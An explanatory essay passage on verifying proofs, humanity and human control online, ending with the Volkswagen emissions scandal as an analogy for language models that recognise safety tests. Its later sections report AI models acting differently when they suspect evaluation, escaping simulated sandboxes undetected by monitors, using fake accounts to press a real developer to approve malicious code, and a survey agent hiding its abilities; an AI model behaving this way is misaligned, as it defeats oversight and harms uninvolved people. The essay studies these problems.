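Adi Shamir soon built on sum-check to verify more than arithmetic. He showed that a prover can convince a limited verifier of the answer to any question a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation took. One such question is which player can force a win from a given position on a very large Hex board.

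### Proving the wrong statement

A perfect checker can still confirm a statement that does not mean what people think. Buzzard gives a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would quickly notice a mistake that makes a statement false, because nobody could prove it. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous because they make the proof easier. An optimiser rewarded for finished proofs would tend to find them.

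Reading the statement is the obvious defence, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. According to Xena, the formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because many mistakes would have made the theorem false.

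A formal proof sometimes covers less than readers might assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Szeider checked the Lean statement for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found it correct, although its bound is weaker than the paper's.

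In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that no program can reliably translate mathematical prose into formal language without changing its meaning. Resolving the ambiguities is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do in general. They also found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one. Such a mismatch matters to someone who wants to rely on the written argument, but a correct formal statement with a valid formal proof is enough to establish that the theorem is true.

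### Could anyone prove that humans control an institution?

Some claims about human control can be written formally. For example, a bank could prove that its software never sends a payment without a valid signature from one of ten approved keys. These proofs used to take a great deal of work. Langley recalls that the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. AI could make such proofs much more common.

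The proof about the bank's software would not show who holds the ten keys or whether those people read what they sign. Human control, in the sense that people's own decisions determine what an institution does, has no agreed formal definition. It would be too weak to require only that at least one human decision can change at least one outcome, since an institution that let people choose only the colour of its letterhead would pass. Requiring every human decision to take effect would be too strict, because courts and budgets rightly block some decisions even where people are in control. A useful definition would have to specify which decisions matter and how much effect they should have, and people disagree about both.

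The Riemann hypothesis had meant the same thing for more than 150 years, and people with no stake in this proof had written the formal version. A definition of human control would be new, and the institution it applied to would have a stake in its wording. Suppose a rule requires a person to approve every "major decision", and an AI system writes the thousands of lines that define the term. If the definition is so narrow that no decision qualifies, the system can easily prove that the institution complies.

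Even with a good definition, a proof about an institution depends on facts about the world that a checker cannot confirm by comparing symbols. For example, a formal proof could show that a program counted a million recorded votes correctly, however complicated the rules, but not that a million different people had cast them.

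## Proving that an account belongs to one human

An online service that wants each vote to come from a different person has to check that a human is present rather than a program, that the human is unique, so nobody votes under several names, and that the human is deciding, so the choice is not made by a machine or by somebody else. Evidence for one of these claims may be weak evidence for the others. Someone who solves puzzles for a spammer is present but not unique. A survey participant who pastes in a chatbot's answers may be present and unique without deciding anything.

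### Puzzles that only people could solve

For about two decades websites have tested whether visitors are human with CAPTCHAs, short tasks meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as reading distorted letters. The name stands for "completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart". The inventors argued that the harder the AI problem behind a CAPTCHA, the more secure the CAPTCHA would be, much as a digital signature depends on a hard mathematical problem. But programs that can read messy text or recognise a bus are commercially valuable, so companies spent heavily on developing them.

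Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds popular websites use. They compared the results with the fastest attacks other researchers had published.

| CAPTCHA | People's time | People's accuracy | Bots' time | Bots' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
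| reCAPTCHA, click | 3–5 s | 71–85% | 1.4 s | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA, images | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCAPTCHA, images | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |

The comparison is rough, because the bots faced different puzzles, and accuracy on distorted text was measured by how often people agreed with each other. Still, the puzzles seem to have burdened honest visitors more than fakers, the reverse of the usual order. In a follow-up study, 30 per cent of those who started gave up before the end. Spammers without good software could also pay people to solve the puzzles.

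Newer puzzles do somewhat better. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of interactive CAPTCHA. The best model solved 90 per cent of the basic puzzles and 62 per cent of harder ones. When models also had to produce a plausible sequence of clicks and drags, the top score was 45 per cent. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that people solved 94.1 per cent of 4,000 puzzles, while three commercial models solved between 49.4 and 69.2 per cent. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies. Even a 49.4 per cent pass rate is enough for an attacker if the site allows retries, because it gives an 87 per cent chance of passing at least once in three independent tries.

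### Passing for a person in conversation

Conversation used to be a much harder test for a machine to pass. In the version Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 such games with 284 participants, either psychology students or workers from the survey platform Prolific. Each interrogator chatted with both side by side for five minutes.

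In five-minute games, interrogators picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, over a real human 73 per cent of the time when its instructions told it to play a shy young person who used slang. They would have done better by guessing at random. Without that persona, it won only 36 per cent of its games. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23 per cent, which shows that the interrogators were not just guessing. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or told their chat partner to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this. Five minutes is short, and someone who knows the supposed person could ask better questions, but most online services can give each visitor much less than five minutes of human attention.

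### AI agents in online surveys

Survey companies pay people a small fee for each completed questionnaire, so they have a direct interest in detecting machines. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that took on a random age, income, education and party, remembered its earlier answers, and typed with plausible mistakes. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials of the standard questions for catching careless respondents. It also hid its abilities, declining 97.7 per cent of the time when asked to do things few people can, such as recite the US Constitution.

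Westwood then looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a set of questions is much easier than keeping an account on a managed platform, which checks devices, follows each account over time and looks for groups of accounts that behave alike. Two of the five researchers have worked for or advised Prolific, which sells access to survey participants. Prolific also funded a study that found likely AI text in fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). On a thirteenth platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the figure was around 16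 per cent. Westwood replied that nobody outside Prolific could test its detector.

The best evidence so far is *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), which tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, to learn how often real humans fail. Five tests worked well, and none of the five assumed that AI is less able than people. One measured typing rhythm, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. In the in-person group, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five, compared with 6 per cent on Prolific and 41 per cent on MTurk. Some of the online failures may have been people who pasted text or looked things up.

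All the commercial AI agents failed the tests when they worked from short, general instructions. So did six agents that experts had designed without seeing the tests. A seventh, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, was never caught, but each run cost $6.23, more than the $1 the survey paid.

In the first section's condition for profitable faking, the detection probability *p* was zero for the seventh agent, so only the production cost *c* protected the survey. If that cost halves every year, it will fall below $1 in about three years. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, call this protection "not very reassuring" for this reason, and add that the next designer can learn what to avoid from every published test.

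A faker may also want to change the result, in which case the cost of faking should be compared with the value of that change rather than with the fee. At $6.23 each, Westwood's 52 fake responses would cost $324, plus the cost of getting 52 accounts into the sample. That extra cost depends on how hard it is to open an account, and it may be most of the total, as Rothschild and colleagues would presumably stress.

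Verifying that an account belongs to a real person would not show who is deciding its answers, because someone with a verified passport can still submit a chatbot's opinion. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific, which advertises ID-checked participants. In that study, 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, though some may have had innocent reasons.

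### One person under many names

Even a perfect test for human presence would let one human open a hundred accounts. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that such attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination.

Suppose opening an account requires solving a puzzle that takes a laptop an hour. Someone with 1,000 laptops can open 1,000 accounts in that hour, and even someone with one laptop can open 24 in a day unless everyone has to solve their puzzle during the same hour. The puzzle therefore limits each person to one account only if everyone has similar computing power and solves it at the same time.

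An authority that certifies identities can do better, but it still needs a way to tell whether it has seen someone before. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for this, and that in practice checking requires a manual or in-person process. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

Another approach is to accept that people may use several names and choose rules under which they gain nothing by it. The economist and computer scientist Makoto Yokoo and colleagues call such rules false-name-proof. Setting the office thermostat to the median preference is strategyproof but not false-name-proof. The median of the five honest reports was 19 degrees, but if the person who prefers 24 adds four invented colleagues who agree, the median of the nine reports is 24. Using the lowest report would prevent this, since extra names cannot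 raise it, but then the person who wants the coldest office always sets the temperature.

Auctions have the same weakness. Suppose an auctioneer sells two adjoining plots of land by accepting the combination of bids with the highest total, and charges each winner what their presence costs the other bidders. This rule is strategyproof if everyone has only one name. Ann would pay up to 100 for the pair and Bob up to 80, and neither wants a single plot. If both bid honestly, Ann wins and pays 80. But Bob can enter as two fake bidders, each bidding 90 for a different plot. Their bids total 180, so they win. Without the first fake bidder, Ann would win and get land she values at 100. With the first fake bidder, the other bidders get only the one plot that the second bid 90 for, so the first pays the difference of 10. The second also pays 10, and Bob gets both plots for 20.

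The auctioneer could prevent this by selling the plots as a single lot, but if the two strangers were real, this would wrongly give Ann land that they valued at 180. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction of several items can be false-name-proof and always give the items to those who value them most. Voting is even more constrained, because with two options, the most responsive even-handed rule that resists false names adopts the voters' choice only if they are unanimous and otherwise tosses a coin. For most purposes, it is therefore better to make sure that each person has only one name.

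### How World ID works

World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, tries to limit each person to one account by scanning irises. A device called the orb photographs a person's eyes, checks that they belong to someone alive, and converts the iris patterns into a string of bits. Two photographs of the same eye never give exactly the same string, so the system measures the share of bits that differ. This share is close to half for different people and much lower for the same person. If a new string is too close to one already on record, the system rejects the newcomer as a duplicate.

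Otherwise the person's phone creates a secret number, and World adds the number's hash to a public list. Later the phone can prove that it holds the secret behind one of the entries without revealing which one. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof. A standard illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. The friend holds one in each hand, swaps them or not behind his back, and asks whether he swapped them. Somebody who can see the colours always answers correctly, while a bluffer would guess correctly 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. The friend becomes convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

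If a person's identity is hidden, the service normally can't tell when they have come back. So that the service can recognize them, the phone also computes a tag by hashing the secret number together with the name of the service, and proves that it did so correctly. The numbers below are invented.

| Person | Secret number | Entry on the public list | Tag in a council vote | Tag at a ticket shop |
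|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 482 | 71 | 33 | 90 |
| Ben | 915 | 26 | 58 | 14 |
| Chen | 377 | 64 | 17 | 45 |

When Ben votes, the council sees the tag 58 and a proof that it belongs to somebody on the list. If 58 appears again, the council rejects the second vote. The ticket shop sees the tag 14, and even if the shop and the council share their records, they cannot tell that 58 and 14 belong to the same person.

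### Why false matches must become rarer

The system has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so the risk of a mistake grows with its success. If the chance that two different people appear to match is *f*, and *N* people have enrolled, the chance that the system wrongly refuses the next person is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*,

the same formula as for the chance that one of *N* employees exposes a fraud.

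| People enrolled | *f* = 1 in a million | *f* = 1 in a billion | *f* = 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 8 billion | almost 100% | 99.97% | 0.8% |

To keep wrongful refusals at 1 per cent, the false-match rate *f* must fall in proportion as the number of people enrolled, *N*, rises, because each new applicant is compared with everyone already enrolled. A fingerprint reader that mistakes one stranger in a million for its owner is fine for unlocking a phone, which takes one comparison, but useless for enrolling a country. Even at a rate of one in a trillion, the system would wrongly refuse about 32 million people while enrolling 8 billion.

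Combining body parts makes a false match much less likely. If a single eye matched a stranger's once in a million comparisons, and the two eyes were independent, both would match once in a trillion. India's national identity system, Aadhaar, which has enrolled more than a billion people, uses ten fingerprints and both irises.

The operator can also reduce false matches by requiring a closer match before it refuses anybody, but then more real duplicates get through. If 1 per cent of repeat enrolments went undetected, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one extra credential, assuming the attempts were independent and nobody stopped them.

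### Regulators and banks

By World's own count, the orbs had verified about 12 million people by the spring of 2025. With that many people enrolled, a system with a false-match rate of one in a billion per comparison would wrongly reject 1.2 per cent of newcomers.

Many people enrolled in return for World's cryptocurrency, and regulators in several countries objected. Kenya suspended enrolment in 2023, and in May 2025 its High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data collected there. Spain and Hong Kong ordered World to stop scanning in 2024. In January 2025 Brazil banned payment for scans, saying it could distort people's consent.

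Bavaria's data protection authority, which supervises the company for the European Union, told it in December 2024 to let people erase their data. Erasure is awkward for any system of this kind because someone whose iris record is deleted can enrol again and hold two credentials, unless the operator also cancels the old one. To have it cancelled, the person must reveal which entry on the list is theirs.

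World has since begun selling to businesses. On 18 October 2026 it announced a package for banks and other financial firms, which it called its "first industry-specific push", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's World Debuts ID Verification for AI Agents* (2026). Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that the investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck are adopting the technology and that firms will keep orbs in their offices to enrol staff. On a Zoom call, a participant's phone camera checks their face against the encrypted record from the orb, and a blue badge then marks them as human and as the person they claim to be. An anonymous proof of uniqueness would not include this identity check, which is useful to a bank because a fraudster posing as its finance director is usually human and could pass an anonymous check.

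The package also includes AgentKit, according to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026). PYMNTS says AgentKit is meant to help businesses determine whether an AI agent represents an actual person. A ticket shop could use this to limit each person to two seats, even if they sent a hundred agents. The shop would learn that a person stands behind the agent, but not whether that person knows what the agent is buying.

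### Who should issue the credential

Steven Adler and colleagues argued in 2024 that no single organisation should decide who counts as a person online. They proposed "personhood credentials", which any trusted issuer could offer if it gave each person at most one credential and if nobody, including the issuer, could link a person's uses of it. The proposal assumed that AI could not pass for a human offline or break sound cryptography, though the weaknesses announced in December 2026 make the second assumption less safe.

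If a system accepts credentials from several issuers, one person can use several credentials. Suppose a vote accepts credentials from five issuers, 10,000 honest people use one each, and 100 cheats use all five. The cheats get 4.8 per cent of the votes, instead of the 1 per cent they would get with one credential each. That could decide a close vote, but it is far better than a system in which one cheat can have 10,000 accounts.

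| Basis of the credential | Why a second one is hard to get | Main weakness | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris scan | Comparison with everyone enrolled | False matches, sale of credentials | People who refuse biometrics |
| Government identity | Civil records | The state can invent or withhold identities | People without documents |
| Vouching | Existing members must vouch for each newcomer | Members vouch for fakes | People with few contacts |
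| In-person events | A body can be in only one place at a time | Organisers invent attendees | People who cannot attend |

Government identity is probably the easiest to adopt, because most people already have it, though roughly 800 million do not. A state could let citizens use the same kind of zero-knowledge proof that World uses to prove that they hold a valid passport.

Vouching networks rely on the pattern of links between accounts. A forger can create a million accounts that all vouch for each other, but needs real members to connect them to everyone else. If the rules accept at most 20 newcomers for each such connection, a forger who fools 50 members gets only 1,000 fakes accepted. Jones and Bergen found that a language model could fool people in conversation, so members would have to vouch only for people they had met in person.

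In-person events come closest to meeting Douceur's conditions. If every town hands out credentials at noon on the same Sunday, each attendee gets only one, no matter how rich they are or how many computers they own. But a corrupt organiser could report 500 attendees when 50 came, so the events need observers.

### Privacy, exclusion and central power

Someone whose iris scan leaks cannot replace their iris the way they could change a password. According to Nusca, World responds that its cryptography creates no central database of individuals and that the company cannot read the encrypted records. The zero-knowledge proof protects people when they use the credential, but it protects them less at enrolment, when they have to trust that the orb runs the published software.

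Tchernichovski and Jacoby favour physical checks such as eye-tracking, because typing and other behaviour will only get easier to imitate. Yet they warn that more verification always means more surveillance. Undocumented workers, political minorities and others with a reason to avoid registers are the most likely to refuse verification, and online surveys were especially good at reaching them. A poll restricted to verified humans could therefore exclude every machine and still misrepresent the public. Adler and colleagues hope to reduce this exclusion by giving people a choice of issuers and limiting when services may demand a credential. This seems plausible if services rarely ask for one, but if every bank does, people may find they need a credential even though the law doesn't require it.

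The objection about power is harder to answer. An issuer can refuse real people and create credentials for people who do not exist. The privacy protections make fake credentials harder to notice, because outsiders see only a list of hashes and cannot find the person behind each one. World's chief product officer told Fortune that everything is "open source and auditable", but an audit of the code would not reveal a false entry made by someone who controls a real orb. Competing issuers help here too, since a service could stop accepting an issuer whose numbers looked implausible, such as more credentials in a town than residents.

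### Labels for human-made work

Some buyers want to know that a person made a particular thing. In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) expect buyers to pay more for verified human work as AI output becomes abundant. What a label has to verify depends on what the buyer is paying for. A therapist's client wants a person's attention, so the label has to verify that a person meaningfully took part. For a handmade bowl, it has to verify that the story of the bowl's origin is true. A client who pays an engineer to approve a bridge wants someone who will answer for mistakes.

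Responsibility is the easiest of these to verify, since a professional register and a court can establish who is liable. But McGurk and Khachaturov warn of "liability laundering", in which a human may sign for a judgement that a machine made.

Claims that a human made a work are the easiest to fake. In 2025, the Authors Guild in the United States introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books that relies on writers' own declarations. Making a false declaration takes almost no effort, and a careful cheat leaves little evidence, so deterrence depends almost entirely on the penalty. Writers also have a reason to hide even slight use of AI. McGurk and Khachaturov cite auction experiments in which people valued art much less after learning that AI was even minimally involved. A personhood credential would at least tie each declaration to one person, who could lose the right to use the mark.

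They suggest that work should count as human when a person's judgement, attention or accountability is an essential part of what the buyer is paying for. This standard treats mixed work sensibly, since a novelist who uses a spelling checker is still the author. But it is harder to check than whether anyone used AI at all, because it depends on what the writer was thinking.

### Credentials for sale or rent

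The holder of a genuine credential can give or sell it to someone else. In 2023, news reports described a black market in which people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere sold verified World accounts for about $30 each. At that price, the 52 identities in Westwood's example would cost about $1,560.

A credential of this kind is useful because it puts a price on false identities, even though it does not eliminate them. Software accounts get cheaper as a forger makes more of them, but each person can sell only one credential, so a buyer who wants a million must find a million sellers and will probably drive up the price. Sellers are also potential witnesses, like the employees of a firm that evades tax, so one of them is likely to expose a large scheme if they know enough about it.

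Issuers can make a credential harder to sell by requiring a new face check each time someone uses it. The seller then has to be present for every use, but can still rent the credential out. A person could spend the day looking into a phone whenever a buyer's software needed to pass a check, much as workers in CAPTCHA farms solve puzzles for bots. Each check would correctly confirm that the seller was there, even though the buyer was making all the decisions.

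Coercion is worse, because the coercer doesn't have to pay the victim. An employer or a violent husband can stand beside the phone during the check. Cryptographers have designed voting systems that let people give a coercer a dummy credential, which appears to work while the system silently discards its votes. This protects someone who can later vote alone, but it offers little to someone who is never alone, or who has been talked into the choice and doesn't know they need protection.

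The same gap exists when someone lawfully delegates to an AI agent, even though there is no victim. Suppose two customers let an assistant manage their savings. One reads each proposal and refuses half of them, while the other approves everything unread. Both have real irises, unique credentials and a valid badge, so the bank receives the same proof from each.

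## Diesel cars and language models that recognise tests

The bank could try to tell its two customers apart by including an obviously bad proposal among the real ones. The customer who approves everything unread would approve it too, unless something marked it as a test, in which case she could refuse it and go on approving the rest. A test is evidence of ordinary behaviour only if the tested party can't recognise the test, or behaves the same way despite recognising it. Stricter standards do not solve this problem. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed tests for some of the world's toughest emissions limits for years because their software recognised when they were being tested.

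### Volkswagen's software

Regulators traditionally measured exhaust in a laboratory, where the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed, published schedule of speeds. Using the same schedule for every car makes the results comparable but also makes the test easy to recognise. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, Volkswagen's software used signals such as speed, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel to work out whether the car was in a laboratory. If it was, the software fully ran the controls on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog, but it cut those controls back on the road.

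In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model of falsified tests, manufacturers pay for each result they inflate. But Volkswagen only had to write the software that recognised tests once, and it then worked in every laboratory test of every car.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected diesels built for strict American limits to run cleanly on the road, and wanted to show this to European regulators. It commissioned West Virginia University to drive three of them with measuring equipment on board. The university reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in a Californian laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that the standard was achievable.

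Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled about half a million cars for a software update, but California's regulators tested updated cars and still found too much NOx on the road. The road measurements showed only that something was wrong. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015 because regulators could keep new cars off the market and had refused to approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. It then said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

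### Emissions on the road

The European Union added a road test to the laboratory one. Portable equipment measures a car's emissions during a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through towns, on country roads and on a motorway. From September 2017, new diesel models could emit at most 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on the road, which is 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. The allowance later fell to 1.43 times the laboratory limit.

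Remote sensing can show whether cars also became cleaner when nobody was testing them. A roadside device shines a beam through the exhaust of each passing car and measures NOx relative to carbon dioxide, while a camera reads the number plate so that researchers can look up the car's model. Each reading covers less than a second of driving, so one car's result means little, but the average over thousands of cars is informative.

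In 2011, four years before Volkswagen's admission, British researchers used this method to report that NOx from diesel cars had barely fallen in well over a decade, although the limits had become much stricter. They could not tell why from the roadside data, and cheating was only part of the reason. Many manufacturers had designed their emissions controls to work well in the narrow range of conditions that the laboratory covered, so they did not need software to identify the test.

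Real emissions fell after the road test arrived. In roadside data from several European cities, diesels approved under the new rules emitted on average less than half as much NOx as the first models sold under the same 80-milligram limit. Better catalysts and manufacturers' fear of another scandal probably explain some of the drop. Older cars stayed on the road, and the new test does not cover very cold weather or unusually aggressive driving.

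### What a recognised test is worth

Suppose that a party recognises a fraction *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those. In the rest it behaves as it does in use, where it fails at a rate *f*. The failure rate that the tester observes is then

(1 − *r*)*f*.

Suppose a model fails 20 per cent of the time in use and recognises 95 per cent of tests (*r* = 0.95). A tester who runs 1,000 tests gets 950 guaranteed passes. The other 50 produce 10 failures, so the observed failure rate is 1 per cent, a twentieth of the true one. Running 100,000 tests would reduce the margin of error to about 0.06 percentage points, but the tester would be just as wrong about the failure rate in ordinary use.

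An observed rate of 1 per cent is consistent with very different rates in use.

| Share of tests recognised, *r* | Failure rate in use, if 1% of tests fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 100% |

Progress is equally hard to measure. If the observed rate falls from 1 to 0.5 per cent in the next version, the failure rate in use may have halved to 10 per cent, or it may still be 20 per cent and *r* may have risen from 0.95 to 0.975.

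Olken's engineers in Indonesia avoided the problem by arriving unannounced at finished roads, and random tax audits avoid it because people file their returns before they know whether they will be audited. A car or an AI model acts during the test itself, so it can respond to any clue that it is being tested.

### Language models that suspect a test

AI developers test their models partly by placing them in invented situations where they could deceive somebody or break a rule. A model's ability to recognise such tests is called evaluation awareness. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested. The same month, Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because the model's responses so often identified them as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari,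 Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic also found the model voiced more suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

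It would be a mistake to put 96 per cent into the formula as *r*. A model can consider that it might be in a test and then act exactly as it would have done anyway, as a driver may wonder about a speed camera while already keeping to the limit. A model may also suspect tests in ordinary use. Let *a* be its failure rate when it suspects a test and *b* its failure rate when it does not, and let *s* be the share of ordinary cases that it mistakes for tests. The failure rate in use then exceeds the observed one by

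(*r* − *s*)(*b* − *a*).

If *r* = 0.96, *a* = 1 per cent and *b* = 20 per cent, the observed failure rate is 1.8 per cent. If the model suspects a test in only a tenth of ordinary cases, it fails in 18 per cent of ordinary cases. If it suspects a test in nine tenths of them, the failure rate is 2.9 per cent. The gap between the observed rate and the ordinary rate disappears if suspicion is equally common in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't affect behaviour.

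### From suspicion to different behaviour

Researchers can estimate the effect of suspicion by suppressing the internal signals that accompany it and rerunning the test. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and was somewhat more deceptive when these signals were suppressed. The rise in deception was larger in the slightly later Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. These results suggest that *b* is higher than *a*, but the size of the difference in a real deployment is unclear because suppressing a signal may also disturb other parts of the model.

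Anthropic used an AI investigator to review the transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit. The investigator had tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge model then scored each transcript. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts reached the level at which awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. This criterion is stricter than AISI's, and the tests also differed. The percentages don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, and cheema complains that Anthropic has published almost no estimate of either.

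The missing estimate matters for judging whether newer models have improved. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. Suppose Mythos 5.2 differed only in recognising tests that Mythos 5 had not, and behaved well in all the tests it recognised. It would have to recognise 92 per cent of them to produce that fall. Recognising only 43 per cent would lower the rate to 22 per cent, so most of the improvement would be real. Recognising 96 per cent would lower the rate to 1.6 per cent with no real improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of training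 or because they knew they were in a test.

Models can also behave worse when they suspect a test. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer, uninvolved in the test, to approve malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the incident. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

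If a model behaves worse when it suspects a test, *a* is higher than *b* and tests exaggerate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour on those grounds. The July incident supports their advice, because the model had mistaken real people for part of the test.

### Measuring in ordinary use

Remote sensing works because it measures the driving that people care about. The equivalent for a language model is to review a random sample of its real work. Nobody then has to estimate *r* or *s*, because the result already reflects any suspicion the model has in ordinary use.

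Reviewing a random sample of real conversations can reveal common failures but will probably miss rare ones. If reviewers find no failure in 3,000 conversations, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they would need about three million conversations without a failure. The behaviour that most worries safety researchers may also depend on an opportunity that has not yet come up, such as access to a critical system. A car's exhaust can be sampled whenever the car is driven, but this behaviour could be observed only once the opportunity arose, when it might already cause a catastrophe. Reviewing real conversations also intrudes on users' privacy.

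Reviewers must also be able to recognise a failure. A NOx sensor measures emissions without relying on the car, whereas people usually rely on another AI model to review an agent's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make this review possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

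In one experiment the institute asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the results for the most weakly protected sandbox. Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused in 64 per cent of all runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16 per cent of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

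### More realistic tests

Europe's road test resembles ordinary driving, and developers can likewise build tests for AI models from real tasks and real software. This reduces *r*. In the example with a 20 per cent failure rate in use, cutting recognition from 95 to 50 per cent would raise the observed failure rate from 1 to 10 per cent. The model would appear to have got worse, even though its failure rate in use was unchanged and the measurement was more accurate.

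A tester can check whether tests are realistic by comparing how often a model classifies tests and ordinary work as likely tests. Equal rates are better evidence of realism than a low rate on the tests alone, but they are not proof, because the model might still be more accurate in the cases that matter.

Realistic tests are riskier with language models than with cars. A car on a road test emits no more than it would on any other trip, but a model that gets a real chance to do serious harm may take it. Testers therefore have to fake something, such as the victim or the bank account, and anything they fake could reveal to the model that it is being tested. AISI's July test shows the danger of faking too little, because the model could reach people outside the test. More capable models will probably notice smaller flaws, so testers may have to keep improving their simulations just to hold *r*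 steady.

### Reading internal states

Engineers can determine what a car does by reading its software, and computer scientists later found the code that Volkswagen's cars used to recognise tests. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights rather than readable code, so researchers have to infer what its internal activity represents.

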